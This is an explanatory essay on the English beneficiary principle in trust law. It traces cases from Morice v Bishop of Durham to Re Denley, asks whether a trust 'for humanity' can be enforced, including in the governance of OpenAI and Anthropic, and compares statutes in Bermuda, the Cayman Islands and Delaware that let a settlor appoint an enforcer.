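# The beneficiary principle: who can enforce a trust for a purpose or for humanity

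## What a trust is and why someone must be able to sue

Under the beneficiary principle, a trust is void unless there are people who can ask a court to enforce it. The rule applies in England and in many of the legal systems that took their trust law from England. Charitable trusts are the main exception, because a public officer can go to court on the public's behalf. The rule matters most to people who want to commit money or power to a goal, such as an independent press or the good of mankind, instead of to particular people.

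A trust is an arrangement in which one party, the trustee, holds property and must use it for others or for a stated purpose. The settlor sets up the trust and supplies the property. A beneficiary is a person for whom the trustee holds the property and who can sue the trustee. An international treaty of 1985, drafted at the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), lists the features by which a court in one country can recognise a trust made in another. HCCH's *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026) explains that the trust property forms a separate fund outside the trustee's own estate. Title to it is in the name of the trustee or of someone acting for the trustee. The trustee has both the power and the duty to manage the fund on the terms of the trust, and must answer for how they do it. The treaty covers property placed with a trustee "for the benefit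 of a beneficiary or for a specified purpose", but each country's law decides whether a trust for a purpose is valid.

HCCH traces the trust to England in about the twelfth century. Knights who went abroad to fight needed someone to hold their property, as did friars whom Church law barred from owning any. The ordinary courts considered only who held title, and the holder could lawfully do as he pleased. A knight who came home to find his land misused had to petition the monarch or, in later centuries, the Lord Chancellor. The trustee's duty developed because particular people with grievances petitioned for help. The answers to their petitions grew into equity, a set of principles that softens the common law and prevails over it where the two conflict.

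### An aunt, a child and £50,000

Suppose a grandfather leaves £50,000 in his will to his daughter, to hold for her young niece until the niece turns eighteen. He is the settlor, the aunt is the trustee and the child is the beneficiary. The bank account is in the aunt's name and the bank will follow her instructions. But the child also has a kind of ownership in the money, which lawyers call an equitable interest. This is more than a personal claim against her aunt, so if the aunt goes bankrupt, her creditors cannot take the fund.

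Now the aunt spends £20,000 of it on a car. The child can sue, through an adult while she is a minor. She will probably want an account first, a full statement of what came into the fund, what went out and where it went, because without one she may never learn about the car. She can then ask the judge to make her aunt restore the money and to remove her as trustee. American statutes list these powers. Illinois General Assembly's *Remedies for breach of trust*, a typical example, includes those three orders and also lets a judge forbid a breach before it happens, suspend the trustee, cut the trustee's pay or put someone else in charge of the property for a time. The same section defines a breach of trust as the violation of a duty that the trustee "owes to a beneficiary", which presupposes that a beneficiary exists.

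Compensation is meant to put the fund back where it should have been, because the child has a right to its proper administration. The aunt does not pay a fine on top. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on a 2014 UK Supreme Court decision explains that compensation matches the loss the trustee caused or the profit the trustee made, and that anything more would be a penalty.

Standing is the right to have a court hear one's claim, and it does not depend on how strong the claim is. A judge would hear the child even if her evidence were thin, but would turn away a neighbour who could prove every penny of the misuse. The grandfather would ordinarily have had no standing even if he had set up the trust in his lifetime. Once a settlor has handed over the property, English courts treat the trust as a matter between trustee and beneficiary, unless the settlor kept some power.

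### The same money for good newspapers

Change one term of the will. The grandfather leaves the £50,000 to his daughter "to promote good newspapers", and again she buys a car.

Nobody is left to ask for the account. The child has no claim, because the money is no longer for her. People who read or write for good newspapers would gain from the gift, but the grandfather gave them no right to it. The attorney general, who enforces charitable trusts, has no legal interest in a private purpose. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* concludes that trustees could treat the property as their own, and no one would have standing to complain.

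English courts treat such a trust as void from the start, and have done so since *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), the case that set the rule. The aunt must return the money to the grandfather's estate, for whoever is entitled to the rest of his property. Oddly, this means the people with the best reason to go to court over a newspaper trust are the heirs, who gain if it fails.

The example is modelled on a real case, *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*. In 1952 Mr Justice Roxburgh considered a settlement of shares in the company that owned *The Observer*, a London Sunday paper. The income was to go to several purposes, including better understanding between nations and, as *Non charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands* quotes it, "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers". The judge held these trusts invalid.

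*Newspaper Trusts* (1952), a note in The Spectator, a weekly with ownership safeguards of its own, called the case "a purely friendly action", brought to put the trust's validity beyond doubt while its principal founder was still alive. No one had stolen anything, but the purposes still failed because the test is whether anyone could sue the trustees, however honest they are. According to the note, the provisions on the trustees' powers and the trust's continuity survived, and only the allocation of the newspaper's profits failed.

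The magazine put that failure down to uncertainty, a defect it thought the founders could easily fix. Vagueness was one of the judge's grounds, but a secondary one, as Clinston Chiok points out in the essay *Do proponents of the human beneficiary principle misunderstand the fundamental principles*. The main problem was that nobody could enforce the trust. A careful lawyer could cure the vagueness by defining "good newspapers" by ownership, accuracy and the number of foreign correspondents, but there would still be no one to enforce the trust.

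### Does a duty need someone to enforce it?

The usual argument for the rule, which Chiok sets out and defends, starts from the premise that every duty corresponds to a right held by someone else. If nobody except the trustee has any right concerning the property, the trustee has no duty concerning it. A person who holds property and owes no duty concerning it is simply its owner. Lord Justice Millett drew the same conclusion in *Armitage v Nurse*, a leading English case on how far a trust deed can excuse a trustee. He said that if beneficiaries have no rights enforceable against the trustees, "there are no trusts".

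The legal philosopher J. W. Harris disagreed in 1971. He argued that a rule backed by a sanction or strong social pressure can impose a duty on a person even if no individual holds a matching right. The obvious example is the trustees of a charity, who have duties though no private person has a right to what the charity does. Harris also pointed to trusts in which the trustees choose which members of a group receive income, and may decide to save it instead. No member can demand a payment, but the trustees are still not free to do as they like.

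Chiok answers that charity came into trust law by historical accident, from the Church courts, and that a definition wide enough to cover every kind of trust explains very little. This is not a strong reply about definitions, since charitable trustees have duties however charity entered trust law. Harris's difficulty is practical. The aunt may have a duty to promote good newspapers, in the sense that a rule requires it of her, but a judge can act on the rule only when someone with standing brings the case, and until then she keeps the car.

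A narrower dispute concerns what the missing person must be. On one reading of the rule, a trust needs someone other than the trustee who owns the benefit of the property. ITPA notes that this reading has been hard to sustain since *McPhail v Doulton*, a House of Lords decision on trusts that let the trustees choose the recipients. A person whom the trustees might choose can sue them, though that person owns no share of the fund. If ownership is unnecessary, perhaps a court needs only a claimant, and a settlor might appoint one. The trusts scholar David Hayton argued for this. Chiok objects that the child watches the trustee well because the money is hers and she wants it back, and that an appointed enforcer would lack this motive.

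### Who enforces which trust

Beneficiaries can enforce a trust for persons, such as the one for the child. The attorney general can enforce a charitable trust, which is a trust for a purpose that courts accept as charitable and for the public benefit. A non-charitable purpose trust is a trust for some other purpose, in which no beneficiary has a right to the property. Under the English rule, such a trust is void because nobody can enforce it.

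Some legislatures have changed the last of these rules. Delaware's statute, for example, allows the founders of a purpose trust to name people who can enforce it. Elsewhere, much depends on whether the purpose is charitable. If the grandfather had left his £50,000 to train poor students as journalists, he would very probably have made a valid charitable trust, since courts have long accepted both education and the relief of poverty as charitable.

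Charitable status keeps the gift from failing, but it also changes who can sue. In *The Punctilio of Humanity* (2026), Apostolos Latsonas imagines a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a library that is about to close. She may take only her costs out of the money. The child can sue her aunt without anyone's permission, but if the friend spends the money on something else, neither the donors nor the library's readers can usually sue her. That falls mainly to an attorney general, who has other work to do and may never hear of the library.

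### Charities that are corporations

Many charities are not trusts. A trust is not a legal person, so it cannot own a building or appear in court, and the trustees do both in their own names. A corporation is a legal person that owns its property itself, and its directors run it. A non-profit corporation has no owners entitled to its profits. This alone does not make it a charity, and many golf clubs and trade associations are non-profits without being charities. But when the corporation's purposes are charitable, courts treat its assets much as they would a charitable trust fund.

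The UK Supreme Court compared a charitable company to a trustee in *Lehtimäki v Cooper* (2020), a case about the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a large English charity set up as a company. Lady Arden described such a company as "analogous to a charitable trustee" because it is bound to apply its assets only to charitable purposes. She held that its members, who vote at its general meetings, are in principle fiduciaries too, meaning that they owe a duty of single-minded loyalty when they vote. But she accepted that the company's constitution shapes what this duty requires in practice, so the comparison does not mean that every rule of trust law applies.

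American charities often take the corporate form as well. OpenAI began as one in 2015, and its founders wrote in the certificate of incorporation, as Latsonas quotes it, that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purpose. The beneficiary principle is no obstacle to such a corporation, since the corporation itself owns the money and its purpose is charitable. But someone must still be able to sue if the directors depart from that purpose. In an ordinary business the stockholders can sue. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the usual position, in which the rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders". A non-profit has no stockholders, so the attorney general matters as much here as with a charitable trust.

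### A duty to humanity

OpenAI's 2018 Charter declared, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In April 2026 its chief executive, Altman, published *Our principles*, which kept the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity but did not repeat the sentence about fiduciary duty. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June. Anthropic names the long-term benefit of humanity as its public purpose, and has given a Delaware purpose trust the power to choose a majority of its board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that those who can enforce it are the company and certain groups of its stockholders.

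OpenAI and Anthropic have both borrowed the language of the aunt and the child, but their position looks more like that of the aunt and the newspapers. Humanity includes everyone who might ever have a complaint, but it cannot instruct a lawyer, and most judges would see a single person who sued as being like the neighbour who noticed the car. This leaves the question of who can sue if either company stops serving humanity.

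## Morice v Bishop of Durham and the rule against purpose trusts

The English rule comes from a dispute over the will of Ann Cracherode, who died childless in 1802. She had inherited land and other property from her brother. Her will made gifts to relatives and appointed her brother's friend Shute Barrington, the Bishop of Durham, as sole executor. The bishop was to pay her debts and legacies, then spend the remainder, about £30,000, on "objects of benevolence and liberality" of his choosing.

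Her cousins Anne and William Morice sued for that remainder. *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, the law report of the first hearing in the High Court of Chancery in 1804, gives the arguments. The bishop told the court that he claimed nothing for himself, so the outcome depended on whether the words described a charity. If they did, he could carry out the gift, and the attorney general, also a defendant, could make him do it. If not, the money belonged to the family.

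The cousins' lawyers attacked the word "liberality", which meant generosity. They said it had once covered combats between gladiators and wild beasts and might now cover a public exhibition of pictures, though neither was charity. They argued that if any of the money could go on such things, the whole gift had to fail. The bishop's side replied that courts had upheld vaguer gifts. In an earlier case the money was for "the poor in general", which nobody could carry out literally, and the court had spent it on forty poor boys at Christ's Hospital, a charity school.

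Sir William Grant, the judge, found for the cousins. A case summary, *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, quotes his definition of charity, which covered the purposes listed in a statute of 1601 and others close enough in spirit. Benevolence and liberality went wider, so the bishop could have followed the will exactly and spent nothing on charity. Grant then asked whether the gift could stand as some other kind of trust. He answered that every trust that is not charitable must have a definite object, and that "there must be somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance", a passage that ITPA treats as the classic source of the rule.

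The bishop appealed to Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, and lost again in 1805. Eldon began from the principle that a court controls how every trust is carried out. A judge must be able to review what the trustee has done, correct it if it was done badly, and carry out the trust himself if the trustee dies. No judge could do this for purposes as vague as the bishop's. But the bishop could not keep the money, because the will had made him a trustee. He held it on a resulting trust, under which property goes back to the giver, or to the giver's family, when the intended trust fails.

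### Newspapers, nuns and a memorial

Three decisions between 1952 and 1960 gave the rule its modern form. In *Re Astor*, which concerned *The Observer*, Mr Justice Roxburgh drew on Lord Parker's 1917 remarks in a dispute over a gift to a secularist society. According to Brown and Iwobi's *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, Roxburgh required "somebody who could enforce a correlative equitable right", meaning a person whose right matches the trustee's duty. His secondary ground was uncertainty, since a judge could hardly measure whether the trustees had maintained good understanding between nations.

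In *Leahy v Attorney-General for New South Wales* (1959), the owner of a sheep station with a twenty-room homestead left it on trust for whichever order of Catholic nuns, or the Christian Brothers, his trustees selected. Some orders of nuns live in seclusion and pray privately, which the law did not accept as charitable because nobody could prove in court that it benefited the public. If the trustees chose one of these orders, the gift could be valid only as a gift to the nuns themselves.

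The Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, rejected that reading. Viscount Simonds could not believe that the owner meant to make every member of an order, scattered around the world, a part-owner of a sheep farm. The owner meant the land to support the order's work, which is a purpose. This was a problem because, as the summary *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales* quotes, "a purpose or object cannot sue". The gift survived only because a New South Wales statute allowed the court to confine it to orders whose work was charitable.

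In *Re Endacott* (1960) a man left about £20,000 to the parish council of North Tawton in Devon to provide "some useful memorial to myself". The Court of Appeal held that these words bound the council as a trustee, that the purpose was not charitable, and that it was too wide and uncertain to carry out. In a passage that Chiok quotes, Lord Evershed stated as a separate requirement that a non-charitable trust must have "ascertained or ascertainable beneficiaries".

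The court declined to add the memorial to a short list of exceptions. Earlier judges had upheld trusts to look after particular animals, maintain graves, say private masses and, in one case, promote fox-hunting. Lord Justice Harman called these decisions "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant".

### Was Morice about enforcement or certainty?

Lawyers still disagree about which defect caused the gift to the bishop to fail. Brown and Iwobi treat the case as the origin of the beneficiary principle. Morris (2020), in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, treats it as a case about certainty, in which the trust failed because its terms gave neither the bishop nor a judge enough guidance.

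Grant's words support both views. An "object" of a trust can be a purpose or a person, so his demand for a definite object could mean clear aims or named people. His next sentence, about somebody in whose favour a court can decree performance, concerns enforcement. Eldon instead kept returning to definition. He said the bishop's purposes were "not sufficiently defined to be controlled and managed by this Court", and did not suggest that a clearer purpose would have failed too.

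Morris has the better reading of Eldon, but the will had both defects, so the decision cannot settle whether either defect alone would have invalidated the trust. A better test is a gift with a clear purpose but nobody to claim the money. George Bernard Shaw left part of his estate to develop an alphabet of forty letters and put one of his plays into it. A court could have checked whether this had been done, but as ITPA notes, the gift still failed on the beneficiary principle in *Re Shaw* (1957). English judges by then required more than a clear purpose, whatever Grant and Eldon had meant.

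### Do the reasons for the rule hold up?

The reason judges most often give for rejecting purpose trusts is that nobody could enforce them, but this is not always true. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite black mare. The court upheld the gift because the residuary legatee, who was entitled to whatever was left over, could complain if the money went elsewhere. In the fox-hunting case, *Re Thompson* (1934), the residuary legatee was a Cambridge college. Nearly every will has a residuary legatee, so, as the trusts scholar James Penner objected, this reasoning would let a court enforce any purpose trust.

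But a residuary legatee can't be relied on to protect the mare. The legatee has a reason to sue if the trustee steals the £50, but if the trustee saves the money by letting the mare go hungry, the legatee may end up with it. Morris reports this objection from another scholar, L. McKay. It makes the argument from enforcement stronger than it first looks, because a purpose usually lacks a claimant who wants it carried out.

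Eldon's concern that a court cannot control a vague purpose explains the decisions in the bishop's case and the Devon memorial case, but not the one on Shaw's alphabet. It is also hard to reconcile with charity law, where vagueness alone does not invalidate a gift. Grant accepted that a gift to charity in general would be valid, with the King or the court settling the details. If a judge could apply a gift for "the poor in general" to forty schoolboys, a judge could presumably also have chosen a useful memorial for North Tawton. In charity cases, though, the judge can draw on a body of law about what counts as charitable, and a public officer can ask for the order.

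The argument that a trustee with no enforceable duty is really an owner also goes back to *Morice*, where Grant said that "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust". Yet the cousins got the money, not the bishop, because Eldon took the word "trust" in the will seriously. So the argument can mean at most that the settlor has failed to give the property to anyone else, not that a trustee whom nobody can control keeps it.

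The trusts scholar Lionel Smith, in *Massively discretionary trusts*, shows the practical importance of ownership by considering creditors. The aunt's creditors cannot take the child's fund, but the child's own creditors may be able to, because the money is in substance hers. In a private purpose trust, the property belongs in substance to nobody. Smith asks why someone should be able to commit assets to his own private purpose and also put them beyond his creditors' reach. He accepts this for charity, where the public benefits. His concern about creditors seems to be the most durable reason for the rule, because it would still apply if someone were willing to sue to enforce the trust.

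### An enforcer who owns nothing

David Hayton answered the argument from enforcement by proposing that a settlor should be able to appoint someone to sue the trustee. He summed up the orthodox view he was attacking in a line that Brown and Iwobi quote: "Just as a car needs an engine, so a trust needs a beneficiary." Hayton thought that the essential requirement was accountability, and that a beneficiary was only the usual way to supply it.

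The case for this is respectable. Grant required somebody in whose favour a court can decree performance but, as Ben McFarlane, another trusts scholar, has pointed out, he did not say that this person must own a share of the property. The attorney general enforces charitable trusts without owning any share of the charity's money. According to Chiok, English courts have never ruled on a private purpose trust whose deed names its own enforcer. They struck down the Astor and Endacott trusts, which named none. Hayton added that, under the statute that gives effect to the Hague treaty on trusts, English law will recognise most such trusts made abroad under legislation that allows enforcers. It would be odd to recognise a Bermudian trust but reject an identical English one.

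One objection is that the enforcer also needs watching. He might be idle or help the trustee steal the money, and a second enforcer appointed to watch him would need watching too. This is true, but beneficiaries can also be idle, and a child beneficiary may not know that the trust exists. Kelvin Low asks why a settlor who has found someone more reliable than the trustee does not make that person the trustee. But companies employ both managers and auditors, and an auditor's honesty is not a reason to have him run the company.

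Paul Matthews, who also holds that a trustee's duty needs a matching right, argues that an arrangement is closer to a contract if a person with no interest in the property can enforce it. The dispute is partly about labels, but the label affects outsiders, because an ordinary contract between two people does not put property beyond the reach of their creditors. Morris adds that a settlor could keep control of the fund by directing the enforcer or taking the job himself, and so shelter money he had never really given away. Hayton's proposal for an enforcer does not address this problem or the one Smith raises.

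Hayton's view remains a minority one in England. Smith notes that even *Underhill and Hayton*, the leading textbook Hayton co-wrote, defines a trust as an obligation to deal with property for the benefit of persons while also arguing for private purpose trusts, an inconsistency it acknowledges. Parliament could change the rule, as several other legislatures have. In 2017 the Law Commission of England and Wales announced a project on modernising trust law, but Brown and Iwobi found in 2025 that it had not yet carried out even the preliminary study.

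### "I hold this property on trust for all humanity"

Suppose a man has £8 million in the bank and signs a paper that reads, "I hold this property on trust for all humanity." English law lets an owner declare himself trustee of his own property without transferring it to anyone, so he would be both settlor and trustee. Whether the trust is valid depends on what he meant by the words.

#### An equal share for everyone

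He might mean that the money belongs to all living people equally. This would be a fixed trust, in which each beneficiary has a set share. With about eight billion people alive, each would be entitled to a tenth of a penny.

English law requires a complete list of the beneficiaries in a trust for equal shares, because the trustee must know how many there are to pay each the right amount. No such list of the human race exists, and about four people are born and about two die every second. The trustee could fix the number by including only those alive at a chosen moment, such as noon on New Year's Day, but still could not list their names.

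A court can make a Benjamin order, named after a 1902 case, which allows trustees to pay out the fund even if they cannot discover where a beneficiary is or whether he is still alive. This helps when a family has lost touch with a relative, but not when a trustee has never had the names of most of the beneficiaries. Brown and Pawlowski, in *Re-thinking administrative unworkability in discretionary trusts*, point out that the cost of finding and paying a vast number of people could consume a fund. Here, the postage for each payment would be more than the share itself.

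If "all humanity" includes people not yet born, the list of beneficiaries can never be complete. A 2009 statute, however, limits most English trusts to 125 years.

#### The trustee chooses who benefits

More plausibly, he means that he will spend the whole £8 million on people but choose which ones. This is a discretionary trust, and the law is less strict about such trusts because of *McPhail v Doulton*, which the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in 1970.

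In 1941 Bertram Baden set up a fund for the staff of an engineering firm, Matthew Hall & Co. *Extracts from the speeches of Lord Hodson (dissenting) and Lord Wilberforce* (2009) reproduces the deed, which required the trustees to make grants out of the income, at their absolute discretion, to employees and former employees or to "any relatives or dependants of any such persons". Baden died in 1960, and his executors argued that the deed was void and that the fund belonged to his estate. As the law then stood, a discretionary trust, like a fixed trust, needed a complete list of beneficiaries, and nobody could list every relative of every past employee.

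The judges disagreed about whether the deed obliged the trustees to pay out the income or merely allowed them to. In *McPhail v Doulton, sub nom Re Baden's Deed Trusts (No 1)* (1970), the House of Lords held that it obliged them and so created a trust. By three votes to two, the court also dropped the requirement for a complete list of beneficiaries. A discretionary trust is valid if one can say with certainty whether any given person is a member of the class. The trustees need not know every relative to decide whether an applicant is one.

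A trust for the settlor's "old friends" fails this test because the phrase has no clear boundary. A trust for humanity passes easily, and it is simpler to apply than Baden's because any claimant could prove without difficulty that he was human. When Baden's case went back to the lower courts, the judges disagreed about applicants who could not prove that they were relatives, as *Certainty of Objects of Trusts and Powers* (2000) describes.

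But Lord Wilberforce, who gave the leading speech in *McPhail*, warned that a trust with perfectly clear words could still be administratively unworkable if its beneficiaries were so "hopelessly wide" that they did not form "anything like a class". His example was a trust for all the residents of Greater London. A trustee with a discretion must survey the people he might benefit before he chooses among them, and if he refuses to act, a court must be able to take over. In *McPhail v Doulton (on appeal from In re Baden's Deed Trusts)*, Lord Wilberforce said the court would do this in the manner "best calculated" to give effect to the settlor's wishes. When there are millions of potential beneficiaries and no guidance on who should come first, both the trustee and the judge have little basis for choosing.

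An English court first struck down a trust on this ground in 1986. West Yorkshire's county council, facing abolition, tried to create a trust for "any or all or some" of the county's inhabitants. The trust would support the local economy, youth and community bodies and minority groups, and tell people what the council's abolition would mean. Because the last purpose was not charitable, the trust could not be a charity. The council argued that it was a private trust for about 2.5 million people, and that it was easy to tell who was an inhabitant. Lord Justice Lloyd was prepared to assume that this was right, but he held that a trust with that many potential beneficiaries was "quite simply unworkable".

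Humanity is more than three thousand times as large as the population of West Yorkshire. In *Re Hay's Settlement Trusts* (1982), Sir Robert Megarry considered something very close to the rich man's trust. He said that a discretionary trust for everyone in the world, apart from a small excluded group, would be unworkable.

The West Yorkshire trust failed because a judge could not have carried it out if the trustees had not, which was the difficulty that worried Eldon. Unlike the trust for Astor's newspapers, it had plenty of people who might have sued, since the council had put forward 2.5 million of them.

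Brown and Pawlowski think the size of the class should matter less now. They imagine a rock star who leaves £10 million for his two million followers on Twitter. Trustees could advertise on social media and use a computer program to pick recipients under an agreed scheme. They would replace unworkability with a test of cost, so that a trust would fail if running it used up more than about half the fund. The rich man's trust might just pass that test if he could invite applications online and pay a few thousand people. But he would still have no standard for choosing those few thousand from eight billion, even if computing made the process cheaper.

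The courts have not adopted the proposal. Solicitors Journal's *Jennings v Appleby* reports a 2026 High Court ruling on a welfare trust that the brothers Frank and Harry Lloyd set up in 1914 for workers at their Kent paper mill and the workers' families and descendants. By the time the trustees asked to wind it up, more than a million people might have qualified. Master Brightwell thought the trust had almost certainly become unworkable, but he held that a court must judge workability as of the day a trust begins. The mill workers' trust therefore remained valid, whereas a trust for humanity would be too wide from the start.

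The rich man could include the whole world if he gave his trustees only a power to distribute, which is a permission, instead of a duty. They could then give money to anyone on earth but would not have to give it to anybody. Someone else must be entitled to whatever they do not give away. Smith describes offshore trusts that name a charity for this role, often one with no link to the family and no real prospect of being paid, which is why lawyers call them Red Cross trusts. The people whom the trustees may choose can hope for money but have no right to it, and in Smith's view they cannot sue for breach of trust. If they could, he observes, a trustee with a power to benefit anyone in the world would owe duties to everyone in the world, which "is not English law."

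#### Humanity as a purpose

Perhaps the rich man meant that he would use the money for the good of mankind, not for eight billion individuals. This is the most natural reading of his words, and the one the law treats most harshly. The good of mankind is a purpose, so no one has a right to have it carried out. It is also at least as vague as benevolence and liberality. One trustee might pay for vaccines, another for a concert hall and a third for a rocket to Mars, and each could say he was serving humanity.

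He could fix the vagueness by choosing a narrower aim, such as ridding the world of one disease, which might well be charitable. If he keeps the broad wording, a court can treat the trust as charitable only if every use the wording allows is charitable. He also cannot ask the judge to treat his declaration as permission to do good rather than a duty, because the Court of Appeal held in 1954 that "a valid power is not to be spelt out of an invalid trust".

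The money then returns to the person who supplied it or to that person's family, as the bishop's £30,000 did. Here the rich man who supplied the money is also the trustee, so he still owns the £8 million he promised to all humanity and can spend it on himself.

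## Re Denley and the trusts that name an enforcer

A person cannot create an English trust for all humanity, but English courts allow a few trusts for animals, graves and monuments. Lawyers call these trusts of imperfect obligation. Wilde (2023) explains in *Re Denley* that the law recognises the trustee's duty in these trusts although no one can enforce it.

### Horses, hounds and graves

In *Pettingall v Pettingall*, the case of the black mare, the judge relied on the executor's undertaking to keep the mare comfortably, as well as on the residuary legatee. Breaking an undertaking to the court is contempt, so the judge gained some hold over the executor. But the executor gave the undertaking freely, and if he had refused, no one could have demanded it on the mare's behalf.

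In *Re Dean* (1889) a man left his trustees eight horses, his hounds and £750 a year to keep them for up to fifty years. Brown and Iwobi report that Mr Justice North saw nothing "illegal or obnoxious" in this. He also rejected the argument that a trust must fail if nobody can enforce it. He compared the gift with money to maintain a monument for ten years, which he thought valid although he could not see who would ask a court to enforce it.

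So a trustee may spend the money on feeding the hounds, and the family cannot claim it. If he refuses, no one can compel him, and the family takes the money.

These trusts must also be short. The 2009 statute that allows most English trusts 125 years does not cover purpose trusts. An older judge-made rule limits them to the lifetime of someone alive at the start plus 21 years, or to 21 years if the deed does not refer to anyone's life. In *Re Hooper* (1932) a man left money for his trustees to care for family graves so far as they legally could, and the judge upheld the gift for 21 years. The fifty years in *Re Dean* fit the rule only if a horse's life counts, but an Irish court held in 1932 that only human lives count.

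### A sports ground in Cheltenham

*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) seemed to offer something stronger. Morris traces the dispute to a 1936 deed that gave trustees land to hold as a sports ground, primarily for the employees of H. H. Martyn & Co, a Cheltenham firm of craftsmen. The trustees could also let other people use it. Employees paid twopence a week to use the ground, and if they stopped wanting it, the land was to go to a hospital.

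Mr Justice Goff upheld the trust, although the deed described a non-charitable purpose and the trust should have failed on the reasoning in *Re Astor*. He thought the beneficiary principle was aimed at trusts for "abstract or impersonal" purposes, because nobody can go to court to enforce them. If carrying out the purpose would benefit particular people, directly or indirectly, they can go to court themselves, unless the benefit is so "indirect or intangible" that it gives them no standing. He also required that the people who benefit be identifiable, as the firm's several hundred employees were.

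Goff then explained that a court could stop the trustees from misusing the land and order them to let the employees in to play. This answers Eldon's worry about purposes that a court cannot control. The employees also had the motive that Chiok finds missing in an appointed enforcer, since they wanted the sports ground for themselves. Morris thinks Goff was wrong to give them standing, partly because they had no money at stake beyond their twopence a week. Their small stake is a reason to doubt that they would sue, but it isn't a reason to deny them standing.

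### Beneficiaries or enforcers?

Lawyers still dispute what kind of trust Goff upheld. Suppose the trustees had let half the ground as a car park and kept £5,000 in rent. The employees could certainly have had the car park closed, but it is less clear whether they could have made the trustees repay the £5,000.

On one view, this was a true purpose trust under which the employees owned nothing and could sue only to have the ground used for sport. They might then have had no claim over the rent. Another view treats them as ordinary beneficiaries. In 1980 Mr Justice Vinelott compared the arrangement to a discretionary trust because he saw no difference in principle between trustees who control how employees use land and trustees who decide which employees receive income. On this view, the employees could have made the trustees pay the £5,000 back into the fund. The narrowest view gives them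 only a right to stop misuse, but Goff expressly said a court could also order the trustees to open the ground.

Wilde argues that the employees were beneficiaries. Goff checked that they formed a certain class, as a judge does with beneficiaries. He also treated the outsiders whom the trustees might admit as people who could benefit under a power. It would be strange if using the field were a purpose when employees did it but a benefit to persons when outsiders did. And if the employees were only enforcers, they would have lost some of their rights under an arrangement that was already valid. In 2022 the High Court treated a nearly identical trust as one for beneficiaries.

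This reading is the more persuasive, but it makes *Re Denley* less useful to anyone who wants a purpose carried out. Under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), beneficiaries who are all adults of sound mind and together own the whole benefit of a trust can end it and take the property. Wilde imagines a father who leaves £1 million to buy his son and daughter-in-law shares in a particular bank. If the couple are beneficiaries, they can ask for the cash instead, but if they are only enforcers, they must take the shares.

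An association that campaigned against performing animals had built up land and investments worth more than £2 million. English law treats the property of such groups as held on trust for the members, so when only one member was left, the court in *Hanchett-Stamford v Attorney-General* (2008) decided that all of it was hers. She had said she wanted to give it to an animal charity, but nothing obliged her to. The Cheltenham employees could not have sold their sports ground as their own, because the workforce kept changing and the hospital was due to receive the land after them.

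### Could humanity use the same argument?

A trust for the good of mankind would fail under *Re Denley* because the class is too large and the benefit too vague, even though everyone belongs to mankind and so would in a sense benefit. Wilde cites the West Yorkshire case as authority that a *Re Denley* trust must also be administratively workable, which a trust for everyone is not.

Vagueness is the more serious problem. A judge can order a trustee to unlock a gate, but no comparable order would make a trustee serve the good of mankind, and no one person could easily prove a loss if the trustee did it badly. A vaccine maker who expected to sell to the trustee would have a more definite interest, but could not sue to enforce the trust. The House of Lords considered a similar example in 1838, in which a father wants his son to go to a particular school. The schoolmaster would profit, but he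 could not sue to have the boy sent there.

Even if courts did let such people sue, they might not be much use as enforcers. Wilde imagines a trust to teach the people of Reading the merits of a political viewpoint. A local candidate who shares that viewpoint would benefit, but might never hear of the trust. If several candidates did hear of it, each would want the money spent on their own election.

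The size of the class alone would matter less if the purpose were clear. If the rich man bought a field and opened it to all humanity for sport, his trustee would not have to choose among eight billion people, because anyone who turned up could play. But a sports ground open to everyone would very probably be charitable, so he would not need *Re Denley*.

### Statutes that provide for an enforcer

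Several legislatures have changed the rule and now let a settlor appoint someone to sue the trustee, as David Hayton urged England to do. Bermuda did so in 1989 and substantially amended its rules in 1998. In *Purpose trusts a perplexing ruling*, Robinson calls the 1989 change a "very significant and deliberate departure" from the common law. The Cayman Islands followed in 1997 with the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law (STAR), whose rules are now in Part VIII of the Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020).

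Many US states have adopted the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that each legislature can alter. Section 409 covers purpose trusts, and Pennsylvania's version is Pennsylvania Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*. Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, has its own rule in section 3556 of title 12 of its code. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* rewrote that section in August 2025 for both existing and new trusts. The time limits are in Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations*.

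| Law | Who can enforce the trust | Who appoints an enforcer | If there is no enforcer | How long the trust can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, since 1998 | Anyone appointed under the deed, a trustee, the settlor unless the deed excludes this, or anyone else with a sufficient interest | The settlor, through the deed | The others can still sue; if none of them is able and willing, the attorney general can | No limit |
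| Cayman Islands (STAR) | Only an enforcer, apart from a fellow trustee or a later one | The settlor, someone the deed authorises, or the court | The trustee must apply to the court within 30 days | No limit |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 409, in Pennsylvania Statutes | A person appointed in the deed or by the court | The settlor, or the court if the deed appoints nobody | The court can appoint one | 21 years |
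| Delaware, section 3556 | An enforcer; the deed can give the enforcer or someone else the sole right to sue | The settlor, through the deed, or the Court of Chancery | The Court of Chancery can appoint one | No limit for money or shares; 110 years for land |

Section 409 allows a trust for a valid non-charitable purpose, even one that the trustee selects, so the Bishop of Durham might have been able to carry out Ann Cracherode's wishes in Pennsylvania, though for only 21 years. That limit is a serious drawback for founders who want a trust to own a business permanently and run it for its staff, customers and community as well as for profit. Oregon State Bar (2025) describes how restrictions in section 409 cause problems for such businesses. In 2019, Oregon passed a separate law for them, on what it calls stewardship trusts.

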